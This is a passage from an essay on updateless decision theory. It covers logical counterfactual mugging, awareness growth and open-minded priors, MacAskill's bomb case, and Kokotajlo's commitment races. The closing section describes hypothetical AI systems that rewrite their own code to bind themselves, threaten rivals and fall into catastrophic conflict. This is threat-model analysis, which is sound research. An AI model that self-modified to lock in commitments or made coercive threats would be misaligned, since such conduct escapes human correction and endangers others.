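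The digit also makes the predictor's task harder. If the digit is really odd, she has to work out what the agent would have done if it had been even. Nesov suggested finding the part of the agent's program that calculates whether the digit is odd, replacing its output with the opposite answer, and running the rest. A commenter objected that a program may have no such separate part, in which case the result depends on how the predictor makes the replacement. She avoids the problem if she asks only what the agent would do if *told* that the digit is even, since she can run the program on that message. This works less well for an agent that checks the digit for itself.

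Another suggestion is to compare the lengths of proofs. When the digit is odd, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both true, but one may have a much shorter proof, and the predictor could rely on that one. A reader replied that if it were very easy to prove the digit odd, both statements would have short proofs, and an agent willing to pay might lose its reward for a reason unrelated to its policy. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes a method that tries to score contradictory theories by the share of consistency requirements they satisfy. The method gives a score even to false mathematical statements, but it has trouble when the predictor has to say what the agent would do if a digit were different.

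*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a 2012 LessWrong post, gives the best argument for paying despite these difficulties. An AI has to write a program P that will play the game with the millionth digit of pi. The AI cannot calculate the digit, but P will be able to, and the winnings go to the AI. The AI only has to decide whether P pays when asked, which is the same as deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that bets on digits as it bets on coins will take the bet, so it writes a program that still pays after proving that the digit is even.

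If the AI would want P to pay, it seems the AI should also pay if it plays the game itself after gaining more computing power. The post calls this conclusion startling. To P, the digit may be as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4, so P is giving up money for the sake of a world it can see is as impossible as one where 2 + 2 = 5.

### Where the agent could stop

An agent has at least three places to draw the line, which differ in what they require of its prior.

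| What the agent ignores | Pays after the coin toss? | Pays after calculating the digit? | Prior it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | Its current beliefs |
| Its observations | Yes | No | Beliefs about what it might observe, including everything it has calculated so far |
| Its observations and its calculations | Yes | Yes, if the prior is early enough | Beliefs about mathematics from before it did the calculations |

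An agent that ignores nothing makes the best response to the world it believes it is in, and it benefits from whatever it learns. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann favors this option. But the agent will want to bind itself whenever it sees a game like Nesov's coming. For example, it could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it refuses to pay the predictor. An AI that could rewrite its own code would have a reason to stop following this theory. An agent that updates on everything can still be consistent over time in one sense. If it practices what philosophers call sophisticated choice, it foresees that it will refuse, so it never makes a plan that it later abandons. But it does worse than an agent that can bind itself.

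An agent that ignores its observations but uses its calculations follows the $4,950 policy in the coin game and never has to treat 2 + 2 = 5 as possible. One researcher who prefers this option says that it never discourages clear thinking. He accepts that the agent will refuse to pay in the digit game, but he expects such games to be rare. An agent that foresaw such a game could also build another agent to play it.

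The result may be harder to accept in Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor did. If the agent does so first and treats the answer as settled, it takes both boxes. A predictor who understands this about the agent leaves box B empty. An agent that chose its policy before using the calculation would take only box B and get the million. Demski counts this as a case where ignoring the calculation is all upside.

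The distinction between observing and calculating is also in dispute. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on formalizing logical updatelessness, cites W. V. Quine's argument that no sharp line separates truths of logic from truths of experience. A researcher replied that the line is clear enough for a program, which has a channel for observations and does everything else internally. Another commenter proposed testing whether unlimited computing power would settle a question. It would settle every mathematical question the agent could calculate, but it wouldn't reveal how a coin had landed.

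Both definitions are precise enough to use, but the first has odd results. Suppose one agent looks up the 10,000th digit of pi in a printed table and another calculates it. Under the first definition, the agent with the table should ignore the digit and pay, while the other should use it and refuse, even though both know the same fact. Under the unlimited-computing test, both should use the digit because both could have calculated it, but this means the agent with the table would use a digit it had only read.

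The distinction becomes even less clear if the predictor first asks the agent for a random number n and then uses the nth digit of pi. Even an agent that knew every digit would not have known in advance which n it would name, so it would treat n as an observation, ignore it, and pay. The game still depends on a digit of pi that the agent can calculate, but the uncertainty is now about the choice of n instead of the digit.

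### Going back to an early prior

An agent that also ignores its calculations needs an account of what it believed before making them. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski proposes running a logical inductor for only a short time and using its early probabilities to choose a policy. The policy can draw on anything the agent works out later. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the early probabilities do not yet reflect what the predictor did, so they can still make the prediction likely to match the agent's choice.

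Garrabrant explains in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* why ignoring mathematical discoveries is harder than ignoring observations. An agent with unlimited computing power is as capable at the start as it will ever be, so it can write down what to do after each possible observation, and its later selves only have to look up the answer. An agent that is still learning mathematics cannot write such a list, because it doesn't yet understand the discoveries it would have to list. It has to choose a complicated program and give that program control. Garrabrant compares this to a person trying to direct a more capable AI.

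The agent also has to decide how long to run the inductor. If it stops too early, it knows too little to choose sensibly and may not even understand the game, but if it stops too late, it has already learned the fact it was supposed to ignore. Demski sees no clear line between "too updateless" and "not updateless enough". In his example, a mugging depends on whether a large number is prime, and the agent has to decide how many quick primality tests to take into account.

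Adding figures to his example shows that the verdict can change more than once. Suppose the predictor has picked a random 100-digit number. She asks for $100 because it isn't prime and would have paid $10,000 if it were. About 1 in 230 numbers of that size is prime, so if an agent has considered only the number's size, it values a policy of paying at about −$56 and refuses. If it has also checked that the number isn't divisible by 2 or 3, the chance of a prime rises to about 1 in 77. The policy is now worth about $32, and the agent pays. If it then finds a larger factor, it knows that the number isn't prime, and it would refuse again if it used this fact. UDT does not specify which of these states of knowledge should count as the prior.

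A commenter on Demski's post showed that even a deliberately limited agent may pay for the wrong reason. In his model of the digit game, the agent can search only short proofs, the predictor can search medium-length ones, and only a long proof reveals the digit. The agent finds a short proof that paying leads to −$100 if the digit is even and $10,000 if it is odd, and it pays. But it can't work out what refusing would lead to, because as far as it knows, a medium-length proof could show that the digit is odd. The predictor could then prove "if the digit is even, the agent pays" about any agent, and she would reward them all. One reply was that an agent using probabilities could learn from experience that such digits are hard to calculate.

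It is also unclear whether the agent's ignorance or the predictor's should count. Suppose a predictor says that she would have given the agent $100 if the second prime number had been 4, and asks for $1 because it is 3. One commenter thought that the agent should ask how the predictor chose this statement, rather than imagine a time when it was unsure about the second prime. If she picks only false statements, she never has to pay out, and the agent should refuse. If she was equally likely to pick a true statement, a policy of paying could be profitable on average. Demski objected to relying on the predictor's beliefs instead of the agent's, because an agent has no reason to abandon a policy chosen from its own prior but might regret a deal based on the predictor's.

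Wei Dai raised a similar difficulty in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. Suppose parties with different values are building an AI together. If they now fix how much weight each set of values gets, they will probably find the weights wrong once they know more mathematics. They could leave the AI to work out the weights later. They could also bargain as if they knew even less than they do, but there is no obvious way to decide how much less.

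By 2018, *Doubts about Updatelessness* reported growing doubt that an agent can be updateless about everything. Policy selection provides only a partial version. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a later proposal for revising an agent's prior when it thinks of new possibilities, does not settle whether the agent should update on logic.

### Soto's trade-off and Yudkowsky's reply

Soto thinks that no theory will remove the need to choose a stopping point. An agent that might play the digit game has a reason not to let its choice depend on the digit, because it can then coordinate with the self it would have been if the digit were different. But it also has reasons to learn the digit, since mathematical knowledge is useful in many situations it can't foresee. Soto calls this a fundamental trade-off between the benefits of learning and the strategic benefits of updatelessness. The trade-off arises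 separately for each thing an agent might find out, such as the hundredth digit of pi or Fermat's Last Theorem.

The trade-off would disappear if the agent knew exactly when each fact would be useful. For example, if the trillionth digit were useful only for answering a question on a television quiz, the agent could plan to calculate it during the quiz and forget it immediately afterwards. But real agents don't know what situations they will face, or even which facts they could learn.

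Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem of what to ignore by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If its rule for choosing facts depends on everything it has learned, those facts already influence its behavior, and it loses the strategic benefit of ignoring them. If the rule doesn't depend on anything it has learned, the agent is simply updateless and can't use its new knowledge to correct a bad rule. If the rule depends on only some facts, the agent needs a further rule to select them. Soto and Demski's framework, in which agents learn mathematics with logical inductors, still left what to update on as a free parameter.

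Yudkowsky objects to the idea that updateless agents are afraid of information. In his view, an updateless agent never has to stay ignorant of anything, unless someone is willing to lose something to punish it for knowing. For such an agent, learning means responding to news as its past self would have wanted, which sometimes means turning down the option that looks best in the branch it is in. An updateless agent can learn the digit and still hand over the $100. It can also use what it learns when that is part of its policy. If a light may turn red or blue and the agent has to press the matching button, the best policy is to look at the light.

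Soto agrees with this description and says he exaggerated when he described agents as scared to learn. He maintains that the trade-off is about what the agent's actions should depend on. The agent must decide this in advance, using a prior that may be badly wrong, and no rule gives the right answer for every prior. Agents with different priors may also choose policies that conflict.

Yudkowsky's reply is convincing for agents like Alexei, who can foresee every possible piece of news and work out the best response to it, but less so for agents with limited computing power. These agents often have to learn a fact before they can tell how their past selves would have wanted them to respond, because their past selves had never considered it. Another researcher's unpublished results suggest that good updateless policies may not be very hard to compute, but the results depend on the assumption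 that an agent's environment contains few facts that are harmful to learn. If that is true of the real world, a rough choice of stopping point may be good enough in practice.

### MacAskill's bomb

So far, an agent that ignores what it knows has lost only $100, but MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case with a much larger loss. The last person in the universe has to take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty but costs $100 to take. Long ago, a predictor simulated this person to decide whether to put a bomb in Left. She would put one there if she predicted that the person would take Right, and leave the box empty if she predicted Left. Her failure rate is 1 in a trillion trillion. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right.

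CDT and EDT agents pay the $100 and live. An FDT agent takes Left, reasoning that if its decision function output "Left", the simulation would have done the same, the box would be empty, and it would save $100. MacAskill considers this worse than any recommendation of CDT or EDT. He says it violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent certain of its situation and of each option's outcome should take the option with the highest value.

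Defenders reply by comparing policies across all the cases in which someone might face this predictor. Of a trillion trillion people who would take Left, about one finds a bomb and dies, and the rest save $100 each. People who would take Right nearly always pay $100. A policy of taking Left therefore has the higher expected value unless avoiding such a death is worth more than $100 trillion trillion. Critics answer that the story contains only one person, who can see the bomb. The trillion trillion cases only represent the probabilities before the prediction, so the other people don't have to exist, but the defenders' argument still requires the person to act on those probabilities after seeing the bomb.

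Guaranteed Payoffs can't settle this disagreement, because it rules out every updateless theory from the start. Paying $100 in counterfactual mugging after learning that the coin landed tails violates it too. Bomb is persuasive because the loss is so large. Far more people can imagine handing over $100 on principle than can imagine burning to death to carry out a policy that would have saved them $100.

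FDT's advice also depends on what the simulation saw, which MacAskill doesn't specify. If it wasn't shown a bomb, the person could follow the policy "take Left unless there is a bomb in it". The simulation would then take Left, so the predictor would almost always leave Left empty. In the rare case of an error, the person would see the bomb and pay $100 to take Right. This policy is better than always taking Left, and an updateless agent would choose it. In a later version of the case, the policy no longer works because the predictor forecasts what the person would do on seeing a bomb.

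The other detail is the failure rate, which the person must have learned from somewhere. Suppose her prior includes a one-in-a-million chance that the predictor's record is a fraud and that the predictor decides at random whether to plant a bomb. A policy of taking Left then carries about a 1 in 2 million chance of death. Taking Left is better only if avoiding that death is worth less than about $200 million, and many people would value it more highly. So an updateless agent takes Left if its prior includes complete trust in the predictor's record, and may take Right if its prior predates that trust. The case describes what the person now believes, but applying UDT also requires specifying which of those beliefs belong in the prior.

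### Values that refer to oneself

Someone who refuses to pay the predictor $100 after tails may understand the probabilities correctly. The person who would have received the $10,000 is at best another possible self, and the one refusing may not care about that self's money.

Dai regards this as a serious problem for his own theory. Philosophers call values indexical if they refer to the person who holds them, as in "I want *me* to be well off". UDT1's utility function ranks whole execution histories, so it can assign value to the welfare of every copy of the agent, or of a copy that fits a certain description, but it cannot pick out a copy as "me". Dai says UDT avoids conflicts between an agent's earlier and later selves partly by assuming the agent has no indexical values.

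A coinless variant of the mugging shows what this leaves out. Suppose a machine is about to copy a woman who cares only about her own money. One copy will wake up in a red room, where she can give up $100 so that the copy in a blue room gets $10,000. Before the copying, the woman expects to wake up in either room with equal probability, so she wants whoever wakes up in the red room to pay, a policy worth $4,950 to her. When she wakes up in the red room, she no longer wants to pay, because she knows the money would go to someone else. Her values referred to "me", and that word now applies to only one of the two copies, so her preference changed even though no outcome has become impossible and she hasn't made a mistake about the facts.

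An infra-Bayesianism researcher compares this to how people discount the future. Someone may prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, yet choose the $110 if both payments are delayed by a year, so their present and future selves disagree. She thinks a rational agent should resolve such conflicts by negotiation among its selves, and that it always makes sense to commit in advance to caring about one's copies. Another commenter sees nothing inconsistent in a person who cares about possible selves only while she might still turn out to be one of them. The argument for committing in advance won't persuade this person if she made no commitment and already knows which room she is in.

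Dai is not sure he would pay in counterfactual mugging himself, but he is more confident that people should build AIs that pay. A designer can choose a utility function that never refers to "me" before the coin lands.

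## Revising the prior when new possibilities come to mind

Whoever builds an agent has to give it a prior, which can only cover possibilities that someone has thought of. If a UDT agent's prior leaves out something important, the agent may choose a poor policy, and UDT has no rule for reconsidering it.

### Awareness growth

Awareness growth occurs when an agent conceives of a possibility for the first time. Until then, the agent has no opinion about it, which differs from assigning it probability zero, because that would mean having considered it and ruled it out.

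Suppose a woman reads for the first time that the world might be a computer simulation. Her awareness grows because she had never considered this possibility. If she then works through an argument that a simulation is quite likely, she is drawing out a consequence and changing a probability she already has. If she found physical evidence for or against a simulation, she would be updating in the ordinary way.

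Many real cases combine a new idea with a change in the probability of an old one. The law that force equals mass times acceleration is new to most people who learn physics. But some had already imagined that a pushed object would never slow down in a vacuum, and had thought it unlikely, so for them part of the lesson only changes a probability. Awareness growth can also leave a decision unchanged. A forecaster who has never thought of natural disasters as a cause of regime change may have allowed for them anyway, by using historical rates that include regime changes caused by disasters.

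The usual rule for learning from evidence, conditionalization, sets the new probability of each claim to its old probability given the evidence. It can't introduce a new possibility. If an agent is certain that either X or Y is true and then thinks of Z, which is incompatible with both, conditionalization keeps "X or Y" at probability 1, so Z gets probability 0.

An agent could prepare by reserving some probability for "something I haven't thought of". Many philosophers consider such catchall hypotheses defective, though de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that standard Bayesianism can handle awareness growth by treating it as the refinement of possibilities the agent already had. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models agents who know that their beliefs may be incomplete but can't say what is missing. If they could, they would give the missing hypotheses a little probability.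 A catchall may make an agent more cautious about committing, but the agent still needs to know what to do when it finds out what the "something" is.

### The procedure, and a game of Chicken

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin propose an answer. They call an updateless agent closed-minded if it ignores awareness growth and carries on with its plan. An open-minded agent does the following:

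1. It notices that it has conceived of a new possibility.
2. It works out the prior it should have had at the start, by its present standards, if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It does not condition this prior on what it has observed.
3. It finds the policy with the highest expected utility under the new prior, considering only policies that are consistent with what it has already done.
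4. It follows that policy from then on.

Their example is a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. A predictor moves first, after perfectly predicting how Alice will respond to each move. A normal predictor swerves if Alice's policy is to dare whatever happens, and dares if she would give way. A "crazy" predictor always dares. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash. If p is the prior probability that the predictor is crazy, her two main policies compare as follows:

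| Alice's policy | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Value if p = 0.05 | Value if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Swerve if the predictor dares | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Always daring is worth −10p, so swerving in response to a dare is better if p is above 0.1.

Alice starts out unaware that crazy predictors exist. As far as she knows, always daring guarantees her 0, so she adopts that policy. Then the predictor dares. If Alice is closed-minded, she dares too and crashes. If she is open-minded, the surprise makes her think of crazy predictors, and she asks what probability she should have given them at the start. If her answer is 0.5, she swerves and loses only 1.

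An agent that simply updated would always swerve at this point, since the predictor has already dared and crashing is worse than swerving. But if Alice, an open-minded agent, decides that p should have been 0.05, she keeps her policy of daring and crashes. She is still updateless, because she evaluates the policy as if the predictor had not yet moved.

A closed-minded agent may also find that its plan no longer makes sense. If a player discovers a rule that forbids the move she had committed to, her original policy gives her no guidance. Macé, Clifton and Kollin don't think this matters much, since she could follow the closest permitted policy instead, but someone would have to define "closest".

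### What the agent gives up by being willing to revise

A normal predictor can exploit an open-minded Alice. If she would set p above 0.1 once she thinks of crazy predictors, the predictor can dare, which makes her think of them and swerve. She then gets −1, whereas the predictor would have swerved if she had been unable to change her mind. So a revisable commitment loses some of the advantage of committing.

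Macé, Clifton and Kollin accept this. They also describe an agent that revises its policy only when this wouldn't make it exploitable. In this game, that agent always dares, which is worth −5 instead of −1 under a revised prior of p = 0.5. They show that in general an agent can't both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that is best under its revised prior, and they prefer the exploitable agent. If Alice had known about crazy predictors from the beginning and given them the same probability, she would still have chosen to swerve, and normal predictors would have dared, so by that standard she has lost nothing by being open-minded.

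This defence depends on how accurate the revised prior is. Suppose one opponent in twenty is crazy, but Alice sets p at 0.5. Every opponent then dares, she always swerves, and she averages −1. A closed-minded agent that always dares would average −0.5. Opponents also have a reason to choose which possibilities they bring to her attention. One critic of the proposal compared this to threatening someone known to give in. A defender replied that others could gain only by telling the agent things it would have wanted to know. But an agent can want to know about crazy predictors and still overestimate how common they are.

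Economists face a similar problem in games where one player can reveal possibilities to another. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) points out that the opponent may have reasons for revealing a possibility, so a player who adds it to her beliefs by a fixed rule may form beliefs that don't fit those reasons. The paper avoids the problem by applying its rule only to possibilities that the newly informed player can't rule out. It is hard to see how Alice could do the same, because ruling out a kind of opponent based on what the opponent just did is a form of updating.

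### Repeated mugging on one toss

Demski defended a broader form of open-mindedness in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). LessWrong's page on *Open-minded updatelessness*, which he edited in May 2026, describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. These changes need not come from awareness growth, for in his main example the agent thinks of nothing new.

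A predictor asks an agent for $100 because a coin landed tails, as in counterfactual mugging. A week later she returns with the same request about the same toss and says she will come back every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, she would have paid the agent $10,000 for each week it would have given her $100 after tails.

Under the original prior, each payment belongs to a policy worth $4,950, so a UDT agent never stops paying. After ten rounds, it has paid $1,000 on a coin it knows landed tails, and the policy of paying in those rounds is still worth $49,500 under that prior. After a hundred rounds, it has paid $10,000 and the policy is worth $495,000. Both amounts grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the comparison never changes. Demski expects that many people who would happily pay for the first few weeks would feel foolish by the hundredth, especially if the predictor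 used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

One reader thought the case was no different from a single mugging with a recurring payment, and Demski conceded that it mostly persuades people who already share his intuition. He puts more weight on a case he calls Lizard World, which resembles the No-mega objection. Suppose an agent on Earth started with a 50 per cent probability of finding itself in a world of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. A UDT agent will then refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth even when it is clear that there are no lizards, whereas an updating agent would soon stop taking the lizards into account.

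Lizard World matters because an agent that has to learn what situation it is in needs a broad prior, which will include many strange worlds. The claim that UDT agents pay in counterfactual mugging assumes that none of these worlds interferes. A reader objected that worlds rewarding a behaviour might be balanced by others punishing it. Demski admitted that he had overstated the danger but doubted that the rewards and punishments would fully cancel out.

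### When to stop using the old prior

Demski suggests a condition called Eventual Learning. Let Pₙ be the agent's beliefs after it has updated on everything observed up to time n. At time t, the agent follows UDT using P_f(t) as its prior, where f(t) increases without limit. The agent therefore updates on every fact eventually, but can delay doing so.

With a delay of ten weeks, for example, the agent would pay ten times on the single toss and then stop, having lost $1,000. If the predictor tossed a new coin each week, the agent would keep paying, because each time it would not yet have updated on the latest toss. This seems a sensible way to treat the two cases, but the condition doesn't determine the delay. An agent with no delay also satisfies it, and refuses the first request. Demski presents Eventual Learning only as a way of showing how UDT can fail to learn, not as a requirement of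 rationality.

Demski also sketches a limit based on the size of the loss. Suppose the agent has $500 and the predictor will ask five times. The agent imagines its heads and tails selves bargaining, and picks the number of payments that maximises the product of their final wealth. Paying twice leaves the heads self with $20,500 and the tails self with $300, for a product of 6,150,000. Paying three times gives 6,100,000, and never paying gives 250,000, so the agent pays twice. Demski calls this hand-wavy. The self that saw tails gains nothing by paying, so it has no reason to bargain unless the mugging is part of a larger deal.

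Any such limit has a drawback, as an imaginary critic in Demski's essay points out. In the first week, the agent still uses the original prior, so it would like to bind its later self to go on paying. Demski answered in 2024 that nobody had proved that UDT agents lack similar incentives to modify themselves. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) have since sketched proofs that a UDT1.1 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy, provided that the agent's expected utility depends only on how it ends up behaving. They find the result unsatisfying because the agent chooses its whole policy at once, and so never has to trust a later decision that it can't foresee. The agent in the proof also has a single fixed prior, so the result doesn't apply to an agent that doubts its prior.

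Demski thinks people are in this position. He imagines that humans have found the right utility function for an AI and only need to give it a prior. They have two candidates and can't tell which one represents their own beliefs, but the AI will be able to. If they start the AI with a 50–50 mixture of the two, they would want it to find out which one represents their beliefs and use that instead. He concludes that people should likewise revise their priors as they learn which prior they endorse.

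A reader replied that an ordinary UDT agent could already do this by following the policy "find out, then act accordingly". Demski agreed that this often works, but gave an example where it fails. An AI thinks it equally likely that puppies or rainbows are valuable, and it will discover which. Puppies are worth 90 if they are the valuable thing, and rainbows are worth 100 if they are. Finding out and making the right thing is worth 95 on average, compared with 50 for always making rainbows. But suppose the valuable thing is equally valuable in the world where the AI would have discovered the opposite. Always making rainbows is then worth 0.5 × 200 = 100, because rainbows would count in both worlds if they are valuable, while finding out is still worth 95. The AI therefore makes rainbows even after learning that only puppies matter. How serious this problem is depends on how much weight a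 reasonable prior would give to such values. The reader wasn't sure that such values made sense.

### Whether there is a prior one would have had

An open-minded agent has to work out what prior it should have had. One critic found the idea of reconstructing a prior suspicious. It requires the agent to remove everything it has learned from observation while keeping everything it has learned by reasoning, and the line between the two is unclear. Alice is supposed to ignore the predictor's dare when she sets p, although the dare is what made her think of crazy predictors. If she bases p on how evolution might have shaped her opponents, as Macé, Clifton and Kollin suggest, she is using knowledge that also came from observation. The problem is worse if an agent first hears of a mathematical claim by reading its proof, because it must then judge how likely the claim would have seemed without the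 proof. Defenders answer, correctly, that every theory that uses logical priors has this difficulty, but that doesn't resolve it.

Philosophers who study rational belief have looked for rules that would settle such questions. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, finds that the available rules are much weaker than the rules for updating on evidence. Suppose someone gives probability 3/12 to Jan being a liberal, 2/12 to her being a centrist and 7/12 to her being a conservative. If he learns that she isn't a conservative, conditionalization gives exactly 3/5 for liberal and 2/5 for centrist. If he instead acquires the concept of a leftist and realises that Jan might be one, no comparable rule determines his new probabilities.

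The most popular candidate, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the agent's old probabilities the same, but it doesn't determine the probability of the new possibility. Keeping the ratios the same can also give the wrong result, as an example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani shows. A guest in Bob's flat hears singing in the shower and gives probability 1/2 to the singer being Bob, who is a tenant, and 1/2 to it being the landlord. "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" are then equally probable. When the guest realises that there might be a second tenant, keeping that ratio fixed forces her to give probability zero to the second tenant being the singer.

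Pettigrew then adapts six arguments for conditionalization to cases of awareness growth. Two of them place no constraint on the new beliefs. Two more require only that a person's old probabilities be a weighted average of those she might come to hold, which permits almost any particular change as long as other possible changes would balance it. The last two require her to keep her old probabilities when a possibility divides into finer ones, but place no constraint on her when the possibility is wholly new. The arguments are weaker in these cases because a person can plan a response to each piece of evidence she might receive, but can't plan for specific possibilities she hasn't conceived of.

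Even the last two arguments apply only while the person still accepts her old prior, and Pettigrew thinks that new possibilities often lead people to abandon it. Roughly, this happens when someone realises that she would have started with different probabilities if she had been aware of more. He thinks that whether she then gives up the prior is a matter of psychology, since there is no norm for when to do so.

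Crazy predictors are a wholly new possibility for Alice, so none of the six arguments determines p. This leaves her choice open, because it depends on whether p is above 0.1. She might treat all kinds of predictor as equally likely. With two kinds, normal and crazy, p is 1/2 and she swerves. But if she first divides normal predictors into ten kinds, p is 1/11 and she dares.

Alice's position would be better if her awareness growth were a refinement, as de Canson holds. If she had reserved 5 per cent for predictors she hadn't thought of, crazy predictors could get at most that much, and she would keep daring. But Pettigrew argues that a person may reasonably change her broader probabilities too. Someone who gave 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative, and then learned that there are two kinds of liberal, might give 1/4 to each of the four positions, which would raise the probability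 of "liberal" from 1/3 to 1/2.

If each set of possibilities and body of evidence had a unique rational prior, as some philosophers believe, that would settle how the agent should revise its own. Pettigrew sets that view aside, and Macé, Clifton and Kollin take the method for setting priors as an input to their model. Pettigrew also points out that most awareness growth is not very disruptive. Someone who realises that Jan might be a leftist has no reason to change his estimate of how many white rhinos remain. The agent can therefore leave most of its prior alone, but its decision depends on the part it has to rebuild.

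Adding possibilities as they come to mind can also weaken the guarantees of Bayesian learning. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* shows that a well-known method of adding them loses the guarantee that an agent's beliefs will come to agree with the true hypothesis. The paper offers a forward-looking version of the method that keeps a form of this guarantee.

The agent has a formula only for choosing a policy from a given prior, and that formula uses whatever account of "what would happen if" the agent already has. It has no formula for deciding whether a thought is a new possibility or a consequence of old ones, what the new prior should be, how long to delay updating, or when to stop being open-minded. Macé, Clifton and Kollin think an agent might want to bind itself to a fixed policy if revising takes too much computing power, or if it expects to acquire beliefs or values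 that it now rejects. It might also do so because other agents can simulate a fixed policy more easily, which makes the commitment more effective.

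## Commitment races and the proposed remedies

In a commitment race, each agent has a reason to bind itself before it learns what the others have done. UDT doesn't specify how long an agent should think before fixing its prior, or what it should expect of other agents facing the same choice.

### A game of Chicken with unseen commitments

Suppose two drivers play Chicken with these illustrative payoffs. If both swerve, each gets 3. If one dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both dare, they crash and each gets 0.

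Before the game, each driver can commit to daring, but must do so without seeing whether the other has committed. A driver who waits will see any commitment the other has made and swerve in response. If both wait, we assume that both swerve.

Let c be the probability that the other driver has already committed unseen. A driver who commits gets 4 if the other waited and 0 if not, for an average of 4(1 − c). A driver who waits gets 3 if the other waited and 1 if not, for an average of 3 − 2c. Committing is therefore better when c is below one half and waiting is better when it is above, so the share of drivers who commit tends towards one half. At that point both drivers commit in a quarter of games, and each expects a payoff of 2, compared with the 3 each would get if neither could commit.

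A worse crash makes committing less attractive. If a crash gives each driver a payoff of −10, committing is the better choice only when c is below 1/12. When c equals 1/12, the drivers crash in one game out of 144, and each driver's expected payoff is about 2.83.

These figures assume that the drivers know c. In the original game, if both believe c is 0.4, both commit every time and always crash. If both believe it is 0.6, both wait and get 3. Neither can check c by looking at the other driver, because a driver who looks first is no longer committing blind. The estimate therefore has to come from a prior.

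FDT gives a different answer for drivers who reason alike. Two exact copies either both commit and get 0 or both wait and get 3, so they wait. Wei Dai found a similar thought in a forum discussion from 2009: an agent can't count on thinking less than its opponents if its decision to think less is correlated with theirs. Waiting can also be the better choice when the copy is imperfect. Suppose the other driver copies the agent's choice with probability s and otherwise never commits. Committing is then worth 4(1 − s) and waiting is worth 3, so the agent should wait if s is above one quarter. But to find s, the agent needs a measure of similarity, which FDT lacks.

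### Kokotajlo's argument

In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that this kind of race is a general danger for consequentialists. By this he means agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about, for example whether someone created them by making a threat. Such agents are bullies who will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, but also cowards who give in to credible threats unless doing so would damage their reputation too much. When two of them interact, the one that commits first can therefore largely control what the other does.

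Kokotajlo uses "first" to refer to the order in which agents reason about each other, not the order in which they act by the clock. Each agent learns about the others on its own timeline while making choices, and a consequentialist gives way to any commitment it has learned about by the time it chooses. Suppose a machine built in 2040 will settle its demands without considering what a machine built in 2030 might do. If the older machine predicts those demands before it settles its own, the newer machine has moved first. Others call this order logical time. In the number game described earlier, the person who wrote 9 was first in logical time because the UDT agent worked out her number before choosing its own.

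Learning about another agent can leave an agent worse off, because once it discovers that the other has made a commitment, it has a reason to yield. The pressure to commit early is greatest when others can observe or simulate the agent's reasoning. They would detect any bluff, so the agent has a constant incentive to make real commitments before it has thought for long.

The worst outcome comes when two agents commit without knowing about each other. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory, then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet years later, these commitments lock them into all-out war.

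These two standards can conflict. Suppose the systems can share $100, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The first can use all of it, but the second has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each system the same fraction of the most it could have gained, so the first gets about $67 and the second about $33. If the first system insists on $67 and the second punishes any demand above $50, they will fail to agree and get nothing, although each is applying a respectable standard of fairness.

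Becoming updateless is a very large commitment of the same kind, because it fixes the agent's response to every threat and offer it will ever meet. Kokotajlo likens it to making many commitments at once. If the agent believes, when it becomes updateless, that many others will predict its demands and give in, it will commit to making demands. If it believes that others have already committed to demands of their own, its best policy may be to accept them. Thinking longer beforehand would give it better beliefs but would also make it later in logical time. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad he had no way to bind himself.

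One reader replied that a UDT agent doesn't need to hurry, because when it meets a threat, it can ask what it would have committed to if it had considered the situation beforehand with its present intelligence. Kokotajlo answered that its present intelligence includes the knowledge that such situations arise, and that it is unclear what to remove. Open-minded updatelessness has the same problem when the agent reconstructs its prior. Another reader thought updateless agents couldn't race, since each only discovers a decision that its program had already determined. Martín Soto replied that neither agent knows its decision while it is still reasoning, and that if it thinks aggression makes the other more likely to back down, this belief will affect what it decides.

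### Objections to the argument

Kokotajlo argues that the incentive to commit early makes it harder for a capable AI to see the disaster coming and make a better commitment, which is what many people first expect it to do. The agent may commit when it is much less wise than it would have become. He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to let a pot of money grow or to end the game and take the larger share. Both would gain by letting it grow for a long time, but each does better by ending the game just before the other does.

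Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo doubts that this would carry over to AI systems. An AI could bind itself completely by rewriting its code, and others could more easily verify that it had done so. Some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against, and may care little about their reputation if they don't expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit weakness. And people do make brutal threats, especially where no government restrains them. Kokotajlo hopes, but doesn't assume, that any AI foolish enough to accept the argument for committing early would also accept other foolish arguments and so be harmless.

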